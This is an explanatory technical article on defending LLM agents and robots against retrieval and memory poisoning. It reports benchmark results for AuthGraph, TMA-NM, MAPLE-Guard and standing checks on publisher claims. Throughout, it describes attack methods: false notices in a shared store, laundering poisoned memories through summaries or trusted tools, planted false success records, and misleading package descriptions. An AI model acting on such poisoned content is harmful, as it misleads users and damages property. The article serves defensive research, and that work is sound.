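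Retrieved text can't mislead a planner that never reads it. But some tasks, such as replying to whichever emails are urgent, can't be planned in advance. For these, the planner reads the retrieved text, but can then add calls only to tools it approved before reading it.

The cost in useful work varied. "Attacks" in the table means the share that succeeded, and AgentDyn is a benchmark of more open-ended tasks.

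| Benchmark and model | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, AuthGraph | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, AuthGraph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o (2024) | 40% | 1% | 79% | 76% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 17% | 1% | 73% | 69% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 39% | 2% | 53% | 51% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 52% | 2% | 50% | 37% |

AuthGraph also took 87% longer per task on AgentDojo and used about four times as many tokens.

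Wang and colleagues exclude attacks that corrupt the source a value is supposed to come from. If an attacker altered the flight search, the fake code would pass the check. This is a serious gap for retrieval poisoning. The person at the front desk never names a route, so the delivery robot's plan would have to list a search of the building's store as the route's source. The false notice is in that store, so its route would also pass.

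PACT has the same problem if it gives everything from one search the same trust level. Its check would then either allow every route the robot found in the store or block them all. To tell the manual from the notice, the check needs a label for each passage, and signatures and other records of origin can help provide one.

### Memories that can't gain authority

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes TMA-NM, a system that labels each memory by how the material arrived when the agent saves it. Memories from the user or a trusted tool can support an action, but memories from web pages and other outside sources can't. If the agent summarises a web page, the summary gets the page's label.

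Before a consequential action, such as a payment, the system looks at the value that matters most, such as the payee. It allows the action in any of three cases:

- No untrusted memory led to that value.
- At least two independent trusted sources support it.
- The user approves that exact action, with an approval that works only once.

Louck used software to examine all 3,270 reachable states of a small model of the system with three memories and at most two sessions. None allowed a forbidden action. The argument for larger systems is partly done by hand, and all of it depends on the origin labels being correct.

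Louck also tested the rule on eight models from 2024 and 2025. The tests used direct attacks and attempts to make poisoned content look trustworthy by passing it through a summary or a trusted tool, or by planting several items that agreed.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundering attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed without asking, if one outside source was the only support |
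| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Judging a memory's content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Tracing what a memory derives from | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 0% |

TMA-NM's zero attack success rates follow more from its rule than from the test, because the system refuses anything labelled untrusted and the test supplied the labels. The rule also worked against attacks that other researchers had designed. Louck's version of MemoryGraft, which plants false records of past successes, succeeded 41% of the time without a defence and never with TMA-NM.

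All four systems allowed every legitimate action that had enough trusted support. The last column shows where TMA-NM delays useful work because the agent has to stop and ask. Louck didn't measure how often two independent trusted sources exist in ordinary work. If the freight lift really breaks down and a caretaker leaves an unsigned note, the robot must ask someone before it changes its route. The person at the front desk may not know whether the lift works, and someone who has to approve dozens of such requests a day may stop reading them.

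Sources also have to be independent in more than name. When an attacker controlled two trusted sources that shared an upstream provider, the attack succeeded 67% of the time against a system that counted them separately. It never succeeded when the system knew about the shared provider and counted the two as one.

### Who may say what about whom?

A legitimate source can make a false claim through the proper channel. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes a coding agent that has to choose between two software packages. The publisher of one falsely states in its own package description that the other is no longer maintained. Checks on origin find nothing wrong, because the description does come from the publisher, the catalogue is the right place to find a package name, and the user did ask the agent to install a package.

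The researchers propose checking the publisher's standing, meaning its entitlement to make claims about a subject. A claim by speaker s about subject u is admissible if

s = u or s ∈ Authority(p)

where Authority(p) is the set of parties entitled to make claims of type p about others. A publisher may describe its own package, and the catalogue's operator may declare any package obsolete. The software doesn't need to know whether a claim is true.

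The researchers wrote false claims for 72 pairs of packages and tested them on gpt-oss-120b (2025) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (2026). The agents chose the attacker's package in 131 of 144 decisions. The attack still succeeded all 72 times when the researchers told Gemini who had written each description. Gemini repeated that the publisher had made the claim and then treated it as a fact. Software that deleted the sentence about the rival package stopped 130 of the 131 successful attacks and changed none of 348 honest choices.

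The result was less clear-cut on 13 other models, where the attack's success rate ranged from 0% with GPT-5.5 to 87.5% with Mistral Nemo and averaged 50.7%. Deletion stopped about nine in ten of the attacks that succeeded without it. A few models chose the attacker's package even when the researchers deleted its whole description, so some of the remaining cases weren't really failures of the defence.

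The check flagged 0.9% of ordinary pairs, so most honest publishers would never notice it. But it would remove a true warning that someone else's package has a security flaw, unless the catalogue listed who may issue such warnings. It also allows every false claim that publishers make about their own products.

A caretaker's standing could determine what their notices may authorise. For example, the building could let caretakers report a broken lift but not open a new route for robots. After a false notice, the robot would wait or ask for help, which would delay the delivery but keep the parcel out of the loading dock.

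### When agents share memories

A poisoned memory can spread if it moves from one agent's private store to one that other agents search. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) checks a memory when an agent saves it, when an agent retrieves it, when it changes from private to shared, and when another agent tries to use it.

The first three checks use a risk score from 0 to 1, a weighted sum of eight warning signs. A memory's origin and its route between agents make up 44% of the weight. The rest covers signs such as instructions in the text and claims that the memory has already been verified. A score of 0.48 keeps a memory out of the search results, but 0.34 is enough to stop it from being shared, because a shared memory can mislead every agent.

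In the main tests, three of eight agents were attackers. The researchers also compared the full system with a version that checked memories only at retrieval, using Gemma 4 31B (2026) on a test of choosing actions in everyday apps:

| Version | Tasks completed correctly | Honest agents' answers that used poison and were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four checks | 88.4% | 0.1% |
| Check at retrieval only | 65.0% | 21.6% |
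| All four checks, not told which answers were correct | 67.7% | 16.3% |

The last row seriously qualifies the results, because the full system relies on the benchmark's answer key, which a deployed system seldom has. After each task, the system uses the key to check whether the agents were right, and adjusts its trust in the memories they used.

It would have to rely on some other sign of success, which can be misleading. Xiong and colleagues add 0.03 to a memory's trust after a success and subtract 0.05 after a failure. Suppose the memory of the loading dock starts at 0.5 and the robot makes ten safe deliveries that way. The memory's trust rises to 0.8, and a theft on the eleventh trip lowers it only to 0.75.

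The system did poorly in one setting. With Gemma and a set of attacks on tool use, 56% of honest agents' answers still used poisoned content and were wrong, compared with 32% for the injection filter PIGuard. When there was no attack, the system lowered the share of tasks completed by at most 1.5 percentage points and often raised it.

### Looking again

A robot can check some stored beliefs by looking. If its memory records a red stool in the corridor, it can go there and look. The household robot that fetched a sticker made that mistake partly because it never looked again before grasping.

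But failing to see something is weak evidence that it isn't there. Shrote, Kannapiran and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memory Is Not Ground Truth*, using a Spot robot and Qwen3-VL-8B, a 2025 model that reads images and text. The model missed the target in 21 of 63 images where a person could see it. It found an orange traffic cone every time but missed a blue office chair in two thirds of the images.

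Looking again from the same place added little information. The researchers sent the robot back to eight viewpoints six times each, and 90% of the time it got the same result as on the previous visit. From three of the viewpoints, it failed to detect the chair all six times, which was the same result it gave after the researchers removed the chair.

Shrote and colleagues therefore don't treat a miss as proof that the object has gone. After one failed check, the robot stops using the memory as a destination and searches elsewhere. It counts another miss as new evidence only if it has moved at least half a metre or turned at least 20 degrees. It keeps the memory, and a later sighting restores it to use.

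Researchers removed a stool and then ran three trials. A robot that kept no record of its earlier failed check chose the stool's old location every time, and the new system never did. All three trials used the same history and ended once the robot had chosen a destination, so they show a change in decisions but not shorter or safer journeys.

The memories in this study were outdated rather than planted, but the rule should also limit a planted memory of a false location to about one wasted trip, unless the attacker has put a convincing sign there. An attacker could still exploit the rule by hiding a real object until the robot stops trusting a true memory. A camera also can't check beliefs about permission, such as whether the building allows robots in the loading dock.

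### Limits on speed, force and area

Some limits apply whatever the robot believes. In their survey of attacks on embodied agents, Liu and colleagues recommend bounds on the values a model can send to the controls, checks on where the robot could end up, and an independent monitor that can stop it. These limits catch a false belief only if it leads to an unusual movement:

| False belief in the store | Limit that could stop the action |
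| --- | --- |
| Robots may drive at 3 metres per second in the corridor | Speed |
| A glass jar needs a very firm grip | Force |
| Deliveries go by the loading dock | Area, if the operator has closed the dock to robots |
| The parcel belongs to a different laboratory | None |
| A bottle of bleach contains water | None |

Safety limits on a robot's movement protect people from its body much better than from its mistakes about what things are and who should have them. For example, a robot moves exactly the same way when it pours bleach into a glass as when it pours water.

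The limits must also come from a source the attacker can't write to. If the software that checks the robot's path reads a poisoned map that shows a staircase as level floor, it will approve a path down the stairs. Liu and colleagues warn that even a perfectly built plan checker gives false assurance if its information about the world is forged.

Time restricts what the robot can check while it moves. The distance it covers before it stops is

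d = v · t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t is the time the check takes and a is its rate of braking. Suppose the robot drives at 1 metre per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. With a check that takes a tenth of a second, it stops within 0.35 metres. A language model that judged a memory's content in Louck's tests took about 2 seconds, which would raise the distance to 2.25 metres. Slowing to 0.3 metres per second would bring it back down to about 0.6 metres.

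Checks on origin are fast enough to run at every step. PACT's took less than 0.3 milliseconds in 99% of cases, and TMA-NM's took about a millionth of a second. But they need labels that slower software may have to produce first. Liu and colleagues suggest running simple geometric checks continuously and calling a language model less often, or when something looks wrong. The best time for the delivery robot's slow checks is before the robot leaves the front desk.

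Stopping a robot has its own risks. An attacker who can trigger the safety checks at will can keep the robot from working, and a robot that halts in a fire exit is a hazard.

### What a retrieval log has to record

An audit can show afterwards what went wrong, but it doesn't stop the action. TMA-NM logs every decision, and each entry contains a hash of the previous one so that nobody can change an old entry without being detected. When Louck switched the log off, the attacks succeeded no more often and the agents completed just as many tasks.

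Prevention and auditing also need different information. To block a call, a monitor needs only the current values and their origins. To explain the call a month later, an investigator needs a record of things that may no longer exist. Xiong and colleagues record each memory event as a source, a destination, the memory, the operation and the time. Liu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep logs of the model, the plan, the action and the physical result. Together with the attacks described so far, this suggests that a useful log would hold:

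- The user's request and every search query the agent wrote from it.
- The version of the embedding model and of the store.
- The full text, score, rank and provenance of every passage the search returned, including those that a filter removed.
- The older memories that led to each new one.
- The tool call, the origin of each argument, and the result of every check.
- The name of anyone who approved the action, and what that person saw.
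- What the robot actually did.

The log should include each passage's text as well as its identifier, because the attacker or an unsuspecting caretaker may delete the passage. In the delivery robot's case, the notice was gone by Tuesday. The log should also include the embedding model's version, because a malicious retriever can mislead an agent even when the store contains no false passages.

Such a log contains private requests and, for a robot, perhaps images of people's homes. It also keeps a copy of the poisoned content, so the agent must not be able to search the log.

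### From a bad action back to its source

With a complete log, an investigator can rerun the decision, leaving out a different passage each time. If the robot stops choosing the loading dock when one passage is missing, that passage probably caused the choice. The investigator should repeat each test several times, since a language model can give different answers to the same input.

This method fails when several passages support the same mistake. If the robot retrieved the notice and both memories of following it, leaving out any one of them would still leave two that lead it to the dock, so none would seem responsible. The investigator could expose the notice's role by leaving out the notice and everything derived from it together, but only if the log records what each memory derives from.

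RAGForensics, a tracing system from 2025, looks for the poisoned passages behind a bad answer. In each round, it retrieves a group of passages from the store and prompts a language model to pick out those likely to be poisoned. It has an advantage over an ordinary filter because it runs after someone has identified a wrong answer, so it can look for passages that support that answer. It should work best when a passage states the wrong answer. It is less suited to AgentPoison, whose planted records described real driving experiences with sensible decisions, and it can't find a poisoned passage if the fault lies in the retriever.

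Tracing can begin only after someone notices the mistake. If every parcel arrives safely through the loading dock for a month, nobody has a reason to look. Once a parcel disappears, the building's manager can use the log to find the notice and both memories of following it, and to see which other robots have read them.
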